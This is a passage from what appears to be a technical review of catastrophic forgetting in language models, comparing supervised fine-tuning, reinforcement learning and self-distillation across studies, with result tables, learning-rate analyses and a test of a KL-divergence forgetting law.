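The smaller models showed the same gap. After SFT on the teacher's answers, scores dropped by 24.2 to 28.9 points for the 1-billion-weight Llama and by 6.2 to 29.5 for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen. After GRPO, no drop exceeded 1.6 points. Self-SFT, which uses the starting model's own correct answers, did not reliably prevent forgetting. It lowered the small Llama's MMLU score by 34.6 points, more than SFT on the teacher's answers did.

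Chen and colleagues ran a much smaller search than Shenfeld's, varying the learning rate only for Self-SFT. Cutting it from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data instead of two.

Some of these losses look more like a change in behavior than lost knowledge. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to GPT-4's, the 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6% of the time before training, 0.0% after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after RL. A model that had only forgotten some facts would still win occasionally, so this one had probably stopped giving ordinary replies. Chen and colleagues didn't retrain their models to see whether old skills came back, so nobody knows how much of the 36-point drop was recoverable.

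### Seven tasks in a row

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven tasks, one after another. Each task was a set of questions about images, such as school science, photographs taken by blind people, geometry and pathology slides. SFT used the datasets' own answers, so the data was not distilled. In RL, the model reasoned before answering, and 90% of the reward was for a correct final answer and 10% for following the required layout.

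Forgetting in the table is the average change from a task's best score to its score at the end of the sequence. The last three columns are general tests that were not part of the training. MMMU has college-level questions with images, and POPE checks whether the model reports objects that aren't in a picture. RLOO and ReMax are RL algorithms that differ from GRPO in how they calculate an answer's advantage.

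| Training | Average of seven tasks | Forgetting measure | MMMU | MMLU-Pro | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 49.5 | – | 52.1 | 47.5 | 86.6 |
| SFT, one task at a time | 54.0 | −10.4 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 81.4 |
| SFT, all tasks together | 62.9 | – | 47.8 | 33.2 | 84.9 |
| GRPO, one task at a time | 60.0 | −2.3 | 54.2 | 48.3 | 88.5 |
| RLOO, one task at a time | 59.6 | −2.1 | 53.7 | 45.1 | 88.2 |
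| ReMax, one task at a time | 53.9 | −3.8 | 48.7 | 35.4 | 85.2 |

RL had less to forget on the pathology questions because it learned far less. GRPO finished at 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. This doesn't explain most of the overall gap in forgetting, however. Adding the forgetting measure back to the final averages gives an average best score of 64.4 for SFT and 62.3 for GRPO, so SFT learned only slightly more at its peak. It then lost most of its gain over the starting model. On the science questions, SFT fell from 95.2% to 76.1%, while GRPO fell from 95.6% to 93.0%.

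SFT on all seven datasets at once still lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14.3 points, so the fall in general ability did not depend on training in sequence. The test prompts asked for reasoning that the SFT answers lacked, but this mismatch explains at most part of the fall. When Lai and colleagues asked for direct answers instead, SFT in sequence still lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 40.0% to 30.1%.

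ReMax did poorly for an RL method. Its average was about the same as SFT's, and it lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning, though it gained a point with direct answers. RL results therefore vary by method, and the strong results come mainly from GRPO and RLOO.

The gap reappeared in shorter experiments with other instruct models. Over three image tasks, the forgetting measure was −7.1 for SFT and −0.2 for GRPO with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. With the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on school mathematics and then medical exam questions, it was −10.4 for SFT and −1.8 for GRPO. Changing the order of the tasks made little difference to GRPO. However, Lai and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and in the main experiment the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT (1 × 10⁻⁵) than for RL (1 × 10⁻⁶).

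### Harder tasks make RL forget too

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object that Lai's datasets were two to seven years older than the model. The model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which would make the tasks easier to learn and retain. They built a sequence of five tasks, including navigation, visual puzzles and financial charts, from datasets released between May and October 2025. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, apparently an instruct model, on this sequence.

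RL did forget a good deal in this comparison, though less than SFT on average. With GRPO and no KL penalty, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when measured right after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. Across eleven scores on other image benchmarks, the starting model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%, but GRPO did worse than SFT on two of the eleven.

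These results show that RL does not always preserve old skills, but they support the weaker claim that it forgets less than SFT, which lost more than twice as much on the outside benchmarks. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found the same ordering when they taught Qwen2-VL-2B to recognize 200 kinds of image, 20 at a time. The model trained with GRPO stayed ahead of the one trained with SFT throughout but still forgot noticeably.

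In some experiments, RL forgot less than SFT but learned more slowly. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned a science question task faster with SFT than with RL, but forgot more. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reports the same trade-off for Qwen2.5-VL models learning jigsaw puzzles, which were chosen because they were absent from pretraining data. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot models forgot little when trained on one task after another with RL, but forgot a lot when trained with SFT instead.

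### When a teacher's wording causes wrong answers

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training on thousands of correct answers can make a model worse. It studies a classifier with one layer of weights, which is simple enough to analyze exactly but is not a language model. Every question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and each answer can be worded in several ways, as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. All tasks share one rule for which answer is correct, but they differ in their typical questions and in the wordings their teachers use most often.

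The classifier gives each wording a score and outputs the one with the highest. For a question x, it chooses answer 1 over answer 0 when

$$\langle \Delta\alpha, x\rangle + \max_{a \in A_1}\langle \beta_a, x\rangle - \max_{a \in A_0}\langle \beta_a, x\rangle > 0$$

A₁ and A₀ are the sets of wordings for the two answers. Δα is the difference between the average weights of the two sets, and β for each wording a is the difference between its weight and the average for its set. The first term represents the meaning, and the other two represent preferences among wordings of the same answer.

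Suppose a classifier gives both wordings of the right answer to an old question a score of 1.0 and both wordings of the wrong answer a score of 0.5, so it answers correctly. SFT on a new task, with a teacher that always words the second answer the same way, might move that answer's two scores on the old question to 1.3 and −0.3. Their average is still 0.5, but the teacher's wording now scores above 1.0, so the classifier gets the old question wrong. RL gives the same reward for every wording of a correct answer, so if the classifier starts with no preference among them, training doesn't create one.

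Liang and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions and from a perfect starting point, SFT produces errors on both the old and new tasks for a limited stretch of training, while RL produces none. The errors disappear with enough further SFT, which loosely resembles the recovery Ren and colleagues saw in longer runs. The proof assumes idealized updates, averaged over unlimited questions. In simulations of eight tasks with only 25 questions each, RL also made errors, but it forgot less than SFT at every learning rate tested. When the simulated teachers had no preferred wordings, the gap between SFT and RL disappeared under the idealized updates.

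The result shows that style alone can cause forgetting, at least in this classifier. It doesn't measure how much style matters in a language model, which starts out much more likely to use some wordings than others, produces long answers and may be trained on new tasks that conflict with old ones.

### Conditions the comparisons did not cover

The three main studies compared the two methods only on models with up to 8 billion weights. Shenfeld and colleagues say their findings may not hold for the largest models, and Chen and colleagues leave larger models and datasets to future research.

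All the language models started as instruct models, so the results don't carry over directly to RL from the base model. Several of the tests of old skills also measure habits that instruction tuning instills, such as following instructions and refusing some requests. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, but they made only one comparison, and it has its own scoring problems.

The new tasks were also narrow. Each of Chen's models trained on only one of the three tasks, whereas a company that makes a general assistant mixes many kinds of examples, often including some that exercise the old skills. Lai's combined dataset was broader, and SFT on it still did damage, but all of its examples were questions about images.

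Finally, a program or simulator could check every answer in these comparisons. Much of what developers want from an assistant, such as tact or good judgment about a risky request, can't be checked this way. For those qualities, RL relies on a reward model, as it did for InstructGPT, where the RL model lost more reading comprehension and translation ability than the SFT model.

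## Does the difference survive careful tuning?

Much of SFT's apparent forgetting comes from the settings researchers chose. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used SFT with two different settings to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to call software tools. With the first, the model scored 67.4% on the new task, but its average on six tests of older skills fell from 65.0% to 54.3%. With the second, it scored 66.3% on the new task, and its average on the older tests fell only to 63.5%.

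A researcher who looked only at new-task accuracy would pick the first setting and then report that SFT forgets badly. Joshi and colleagues argue that choosing settings this way has made SFT look worse than it is, and that developers should also consider how much a model retains.

### Small steps and small batches

The two runs each made two passes over the data and differed only in learning rate and batch size. The gentler run used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, and the harsher one used 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 64. The smaller batch size gave the gentler run four times as many updates, so its small steps could still add up to enough learning.

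Joshi and colleagues found that a batch size of 16 generally taught the new task about as well as larger batches or better, without extra forgetting, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level where severe forgetting began. Adding a third pass at a low learning rate helped only a little, and less than raising the rate did. Gentle settings therefore don't remove the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Raising the learning rate increased forgetting and improved the new skill up to a limit, but the last point or two of improvement often came with far more forgetting than the earlier gains.

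### The comparison with GRPO, run again

Joshi and colleagues also repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, using the same data and tests. The table gives the new-task gain and the average drop on five other tests, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Trained on | Harsher SFT: gain | Drop | Gentler SFT: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
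| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction following | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction following | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

The first row was the worst case for SFT in the original study. With a gentler setting, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost nothing on average. Across the four rows, SFT lost 20 to 32 points more than GRPO with harsher settings, but with gentler ones the difference ranged from about 2 points in SFT's favor to 4 points in GRPO's.

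GRPO forgot less than gentler SFT in both experiments with the 1-billion-parameter model, and on MMLU it also learned more. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown because the published SFT answers contain no reasoning steps. The missing steps may also explain some of GRPO's lead on Countdown in the original study.

Chen and colleagues list a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the original SFT runs on their 8-billion-parameter models, but their released training script uses 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues used the script's rate for the harsher runs and saw severe forgetting, as the original study had. With the lower rate and a smaller batch, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 points after training on instruction following. The original results therefore probably came from the higher rate.

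### Learning on-policy from worked examples

The tool-use task came from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, which introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). SDFT learns from a fixed set of example answers, as SFT does, but trains on text that the model writes itself. One model plays both teacher and student. For each prompt x with an example answer c, training goes through these steps:

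1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher sees the prompt and the example. At each position in the student's answer, it computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way, typically 1–5%, toward the student's.

The loss used in the experiments amounts to

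$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where θ stands for the student's weights, φ for the teacher's, and y with subscript <t for the part of the answer before token t. The divergence runs from the teacher to the student. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT with the opposite direction, but found that this one worked better in practice. In the version they derive, SDFT is equivalent to RL with a reward of log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x), which is high when seeing the example makes the student's answer more likely. It therefore needs no separate scoring procedure.

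The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tool-use problems unaided and all of them when shown an example answer. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the starting model. Its KL divergence to that model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for an SFT-trained model.

In the original experiments, SDFT beat SFT on both new and old tasks. The starting model averaged 65.5% on six tests of old tasks. After training on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions, that average was 53.4–60.2% with SFT and 64.5–65.4% with SDFT. SDFT also scored 4 to 7 points higher on the new tasks. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept each skill with SDFT but lost earlier ones with SFT.

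SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to generate answers during training. It did worse than SFT on chemistry with a 3-billion-parameter model, which was too weak at learning from examples in its prompt to be a good teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues also found it hard to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first.

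They tried 18 combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of passes for SFT, but chose among them by accuracy on the new task alone. The 18 included the gentler tool-use setting that Joshi and colleagues later reported.

### SFT and SDFT tuned by the same rule

Joshi and colleagues then compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing each method's settings to maximize the gain on new tasks minus the drop on prior tasks. They tried 21 settings for SFT and 42 for SDFT, which also requires tuning the teacher's update speed. The new tasks were the chemistry and tool-use tasks plus legal questions from the US bar exam. They measured performance on prior tasks as an average over nine categories, including mathematics, coding and two kinds of safety test.

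The last two columns of the table show the largest new-task gain each method could reach with an average drop of at most 2 or 3 points.

| New task | Method | Gain | Drop | Best gain, drop up to 2 | Best gain, drop up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
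| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

SFT was competitive on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and lost about half as much. Its advantage was even larger when losses were limited to 3 points, where it could gain 18.5 points compared with 7.3 for SFT. These results suggest that SFT does well when a model can learn the new task with small changes, and that on-policy training helps more when the task requires larger changes. This is still a guess, because only the bar exam required larger changes.

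The tool-use figures are less reliable than the others. The test was too small to split, so Joshi and colleagues used the same 97 questions to choose settings and report results. The bar exam scores partly reflect memory, since many test questions are reworded versions of questions in the training set.

SDFT also needed careful tuning. When Joshi and colleagues chose its chemistry settings by new-task accuracy alone, it gained another 1.3 points on the new task but lost another 3.2 to forgetting. With the same change, SFT gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1.

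The selection rule also uses only the average drop, which can hide a large loss in one category. SDFT's chemistry model lost 3.2 points on average but 15.6 on instruction following, where the SFT model lost 9.0. A developer who cared about instruction following might prefer the SFT model.

Results were similar for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. On the bar exam, SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0. On the other two tasks, SFT lost slightly less than SDFT. Severe forgetting still occurred with harsh settings at this size, so the limited capacity of small models can't fully explain it.

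*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results for SDFT, from training two instruct models and two base models on tool use. SDFT preserved old skills better than SFT in three of the four models, but taught the new task less well in three of the four. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its old skills under SDFT, but its accuracy on the new task fell from 52.6% to 35.1%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, SDFT scored 2 points lower than SFT on the new task and 3 points higher on the old ones. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it preserved old skills less well than SFT, mainly because instruction following fell from 40.8% to 17.1%. On-policy training evidently doesn't guarantee retention, even when it starts from a base model.

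### Losses in free-form answers

The harsher tool-use run lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, only slightly, from 71.8% to 70.5%, but instruction following fell from 73.3% to 40.1% and coding from 64.0% to 47.4%. Joshi and colleagues found the same pattern throughout their larger study. At the highest learning rate, with both SFT and SDFT, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require the model to write a free-form answer, and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests.

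The choice of tests therefore affects how bad forgetting looks. When Chen and colleagues trained on MMLU, all five of their other tests required written answers. Four of the six older tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used were multiple-choice, which probably helps explain why they reported smaller losses from SFT.

The knowledge behind the lost answers may again survive, but the two groups of tests also measure different abilities, such as writing a program and choosing the likelier ending to a sentence. A model could truly lose one without the other. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in both formats, which would separate lost knowledge from difficulty in expressing it.

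Tuning didn't remove every serious loss. SFT on the bar exam with the best joint setting lowered the model's mathematics score by 19 points, compared with 2 for SDFT. Both methods lowered the instruction-following score by about 23 points and roughly halved the score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### Five times the learning rate

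Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already argued for low learning rates in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion weights, apparently all instruct models, on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations with worked solutions. The table averages the three models' accuracy on MedCalc and on older tests of instruction following, mathematics and coding, though one model's average omits coding. Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) is a version of SFT that Lin and colleagues designed to reduce forgetting.

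| Learning rate | Method | MedCalc | Older tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | SFT | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | TALR | 54.2 | 50.2 |

With ordinary SFT, the higher learning rate scored 2.4 points higher than the lower rate on MedCalc but 31 points lower on the older tests. Lin and colleagues saved each model at its best MedCalc score, without checking older skills, so the lower rate protected those skills even under the usual selection rule.

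The learning rate that caused damage here was half the "gentle" rate in the tool-use experiment. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues allowed much more training, up to 20 passes over 10,100 examples (about 12,600 updates), while the gentler tool-use run made about 500 updates. A learning rate that is safe for a short run may therefore cause damage in a long one. Too low a rate can also hold back learning, as 5 × 10⁻⁷ did when Lin and colleagues taught mathematics to a coding model. In that experiment, 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance.

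TALR gives less weight to tokens that the model finds improbable, which otherwise dominate the SFT loss. It multiplies the loss on a token of probability p by

$$w = \max\big(p^{1/\tau},\;0.01\big)$$

If τ is 1, a token with probability 0.01 contributes about 0.05 to the loss instead of 4.6. That is less than the 0.09 from a token with probability 0.9. This can stop a model from learning anything hard. One model trained with τ fixed at 1 reached only 21.7% on MedCalc, compared with 57.8% for ordinary SFT at the same learning rate. Lin and colleagues instead set τ in each batch to the median of the answers' average losses, so improbable tokens lose less weight in harder batches. These tokens also gain weight as the model learns and their probability rises.

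TALR helped most at the higher learning rate, where it kept 12 more points on the older tests but scored 1.7 points lower on MedCalc. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate kept another 19 points and scored less than a point lower on MedCalc, so lowering the rate worked better here. A small KL-divergence penalty made little difference. Lin and colleagues conclude that no method they tried removes the trade-off completely.

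### Why small steps might preserve more

Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat each update as moving the model's next-token distribution q a fraction λ of the way toward the new data's distribution p, so that the new distribution is proportional to q^(1−λ) p^λ. If the model must reduce its loss on the new data by Δ, they show that its loss on old data rises by at most

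$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. The reason is that each step has one effect proportional to λ and another proportional to λ². Suppose training takes T steps of size 1/T. The first effect adds up to the same total for any T, but the second adds up to T × 1/T², or 1/T, and shrinks as the steps get smaller.

The formula gives only an upper bound on the loss, so it doesn't prove that large steps must cause more forgetting. Its first term also remains however small the steps are, and the update rule simplifies real SFT.

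Under a second theorem, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example, so an answer with 100 such tokens would allow steps a tenth as large as an answer with one. This is consistent with an experiment on classifying shopping results, in which models trained on labels alone tolerated a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ better than models trained on labels with written reasoning. Distilled reasoning is long and often in an unfamiliar style, so it may need an especially low learning rate.

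Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether low learning rates preserve skills merely because the model learns less. They ran SFT on four base models of 1 billion weights, using conversations with an assistant, and compared checkpoints with the same training loss. Although these checkpoints fitted the new data equally well, the ones trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

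They also measured the angle between the main directions of the model's hidden states before and after training. At the same training loss, higher learning rates had turned these directions further. For single updates early in training, the angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the drop in loss grew more slowly. In an invented example, a step of size s turns the directions by s degrees and lowers the loss by 2s − s². A step of size 1 then turns them 1 degree for each unit of loss removed, while a step of size 0.1 turns them only about 0.53 degrees per unit.

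Rofin and colleagues compared models that had learned the new data equally well. Ren and colleagues, whose base model did worse after one pass at a lower learning rate, compared models after the same number of updates, when the one trained at the lower rate had learned less. Their model's scores were also still recovering from an early collapse, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The best learning rate may also depend on the model's pretraining. In 2025, Springer and colleagues described catastrophic overtraining, in which a model pretrained for longer starts out better but ends up worse after SFT. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pretraining. They argue that lowering the rate leaves the model where the loss curves more sharply, so SFT disturbs old abilities more. If so, a learning rate that was safe for one base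 model may damage another of the same size.

### What remains of the gap

Careful tuning removed most of SFT's disadvantage on several tasks for the instruct models in these experiments, but on-policy training still had some advantages. SDFT did clearly better on the bar exam at both model sizes, and GRPO kept 3 to 4 points more than gentler SFT in the smallest Llama model.

On-policy training also works across a wider range of settings. As the learning rate rose, models trained with SDFT lost earlier abilities more gradually than those trained with SFT, and often lost less once forgetting became severe. This matters because a developer may not have tests for everything a model can do. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require such tests, but neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished harmful runs from safe ones.

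Where tests exist, tuning can take fairly little compute. Testing on three of the nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as testing on all nine. A simple search needed only 4 SFT runs per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam its setting was 2.7 points worse than the best on the combined measure. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much compute to train as SFT, so a few extra SFT runs can use up the compute saved by choosing SFT.

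Some of the original evidence also still holds. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT runs missed their target at a low learning rate. Joshi and colleagues succeeded, but they used a teacher's answers and smaller batches, so their success doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong. Their gentler runs on instruction following also learned less than the harsher ones, by 4.4 points in the larger Llama model.

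The objection about choosing settings by new-task accuracy doesn't apply to *RL's Razor* either, because that study compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. SFT learning rates lower than those it tried might have narrowed the gap, but Joshi and colleagues didn't rerun the study.

The full tuned comparison covers SFT and SDFT but leaves out RL. Joshi and colleagues used GRPO only in the four Llama experiments, with one setting in each, so their results can't show how well GRPO would do after an equally careful search.

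## What predicts forgetting: changed outputs, weights or circuits?

A developer can't test everything a model might lose, so a way to detect forgetting without such tests would be useful. Joshi and colleagues found that the distance the weights had moved did not reliably predict forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues propose measuring how much the model's answers to the new task's prompts have changed. They call the relationship between this change and forgetting an empirical forgetting law.

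### A law that needs no old tasks

Under the proposed law, training on a new task τ causes more forgetting the larger this quantity becomes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model and x is a prompt from the new task. The divergence is measured from π₀ to π. A developer can calculate it during training without any data from old tasks.

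If the law holds, SFT and RL runs with the same divergence should cause equal forgetting, and RL causes less only because it usually learns the task with a smaller divergence.

### Odd and even digits

Testing the law takes hundreds of training runs, which would be very expensive with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network. The old task was to recognize items of clothing in images. The new task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, but the network had to answer by naming a digit. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counted as correct.

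Many different output distributions can therefore be equally accurate. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. One trained network might raise each even digit to 0.198 and lower each odd one to 0.002. Another might give the digit 0 a probability of 0.982 and each of the other nine 0.002. Both output an even digit 99% of the time, but the divergence from the starting network is 0.14 nats for the first and 3.16 for the second. The same is true of language tasks, because a model can word a correct answer in many ways.

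The researchers pretrained the network on 500 digit images and 500 clothing images, labeling each digit image with a random digit of the right parity. They then trained it on digits alone and checked how well it still recognized clothing. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and a second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer of the right parity. The researchers varied the learning rate, schedule and stopping point to get about 500 checkpoints for each method.

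RL again kept more of the old skill at the same accuracy on the new task. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the divergence, the checkpoints from RL and both versions of SFT fell on a single curve, although the two SFT versions forgot different amounts at a given accuracy. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language-model experiments, which started from an instruct model, R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

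They also tried to predict forgetting in the small network from other measurements:

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting to trained model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained to starting model | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
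| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Activation change, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the most that the change can stretch any input. Activations are the values the network computes internally for a given input.

The two directions of KL divergence predicted forgetting almost equally well, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one over the other. It gives much stronger reason to measure changes in outputs rather than weights, because even the weight measure that used data from the old task had an R² of only 0.58.

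In the language models, RL changed activations less than SFT did. At similar new-task accuracy, the representations of Wikipedia paragraphs had a similarity to the starting model's of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, where 1 means no change. But in the small network, the same amount of activation change could accompany different amounts of forgetting, depending on the method. Huan and colleagues' measure of drift in hidden states also predicted performance losses poorly.

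### Changing the labels instead of the method

Harsher training could increase both divergence and forgetting without one causing the other. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on the small network, using SFT in both but changing the labels.

In the first test, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the starting network's outputs. For each image, this means taking the network's probabilities, setting those for digits of the wrong parity to zero and scaling up the rest to add to 1. SFT on labels sampled from this distribution forgot less than RL did. In the second test, they used labels generated by an RL-trained network, and SFT on them matched that network on both tasks to within noise.

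Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models by applying SFT to answers collected during a GRPO run. These models gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than the GRPO models.

These tests are strong evidence that forgetting depends more on the answers a model learns from than on whether the training method is SFT or RL, but weaker evidence that divergence itself causes the forgetting. Labels close to the network's own outputs probably also require smaller changes to its weights and activations, so the tests change several of the rival measurements at once. The closest labels were also very easy to learn, because the network had learned from random labels of the right parity during pretraining, and training on the closest labels nearly continued that training.

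### Instruct models that don't fit the law

Chen and colleagues tested the law on two of their instruct models and found that it only partly held. They estimated the divergence from the starting model to the trained one using 100 examples from each new task's evaluation set. The table shows this divergence beside the average drop on other tests, in percentage points. Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct answers, and SFT trains on correct answers from a larger Llama model.

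| Starting model | Trained on | Self-SFT: KL | Drop | SFT: KL | Drop | GRPO: KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Instruction following | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Instruction following | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
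| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in every row, as the law predicts. Comparing the two kinds of SFT is a harder test, and in four of the six rows the one with the smaller divergence forgot more. Some of those differences in forgetting are small, such as the 1.1 points between the Llama models trained on Countdown.

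The law fits even less well across tasks. GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 in the Llama model with no average loss, while the Qwen model lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a divergence of only 3.0. Across all 18 results, the correlation between divergence and drop is 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is a harsh test, because the law concerns training on a given task and typical divergence varies enormously between tasks. But the results do mean a developer can't use one divergence value as a safe limit for every task.

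The law predicted forgetting less well when models were trained on plain documents. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained instruct models on either 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents. They used several variants of fine-tuning and compared the divergence on the training documents with losses in instruction following and mathematics.

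For the news passages, the correlations were positive but modest, from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative (−0.40, −0.54 and −0.55), so models that had moved further tended to forget less. Each correlation covers only a few trained models, and the biomedical documents generally did less damage. Ordinary fine-tuning on them left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.3%. With losses this small, noise could easily reverse a correlation.

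### Why the new task can't reveal every loss

Two models can behave identically on a new task but differently on an old one. In the two-weight network from the first section, setting b = 0 keeps the old skill and setting b = 0.5 loses it, but both settings give the same output for the new input, so measuring that output cannot distinguish them.

New-task divergence can therefore predict forgetting only if whatever changes the answers to new prompts also tends to change the answers to old ones. Large, poorly targeted weight updates would do both. Shenfeld and colleagues found some evidence for this link in the small network, where training steps that changed its outputs more on digits also tended to move the weights in directions that made it worse at the clothing task. They say they don't know why larger shifts on the new task disrupt old knowledge.

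Divergence measured on the old task has a more direct connection to forgetting. If each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that

$$\text{average drop in old-task score} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]}$$

A divergence of 0.02 nats on the old prompts therefore limits the drop to 10 percentage points. Luo and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for models that learn tasks in sequence. They conclude that keeping a model's behavior on the current task close to its earlier behavior can prevent forgetting only if the new data are similar enough to the old.

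The bound guarantees a small loss when the divergence is small, but a large divergence may be harmless. For example, a model that starts writing "four" where it used to write "4" has changed its outputs a great deal, but its answers are still correct.

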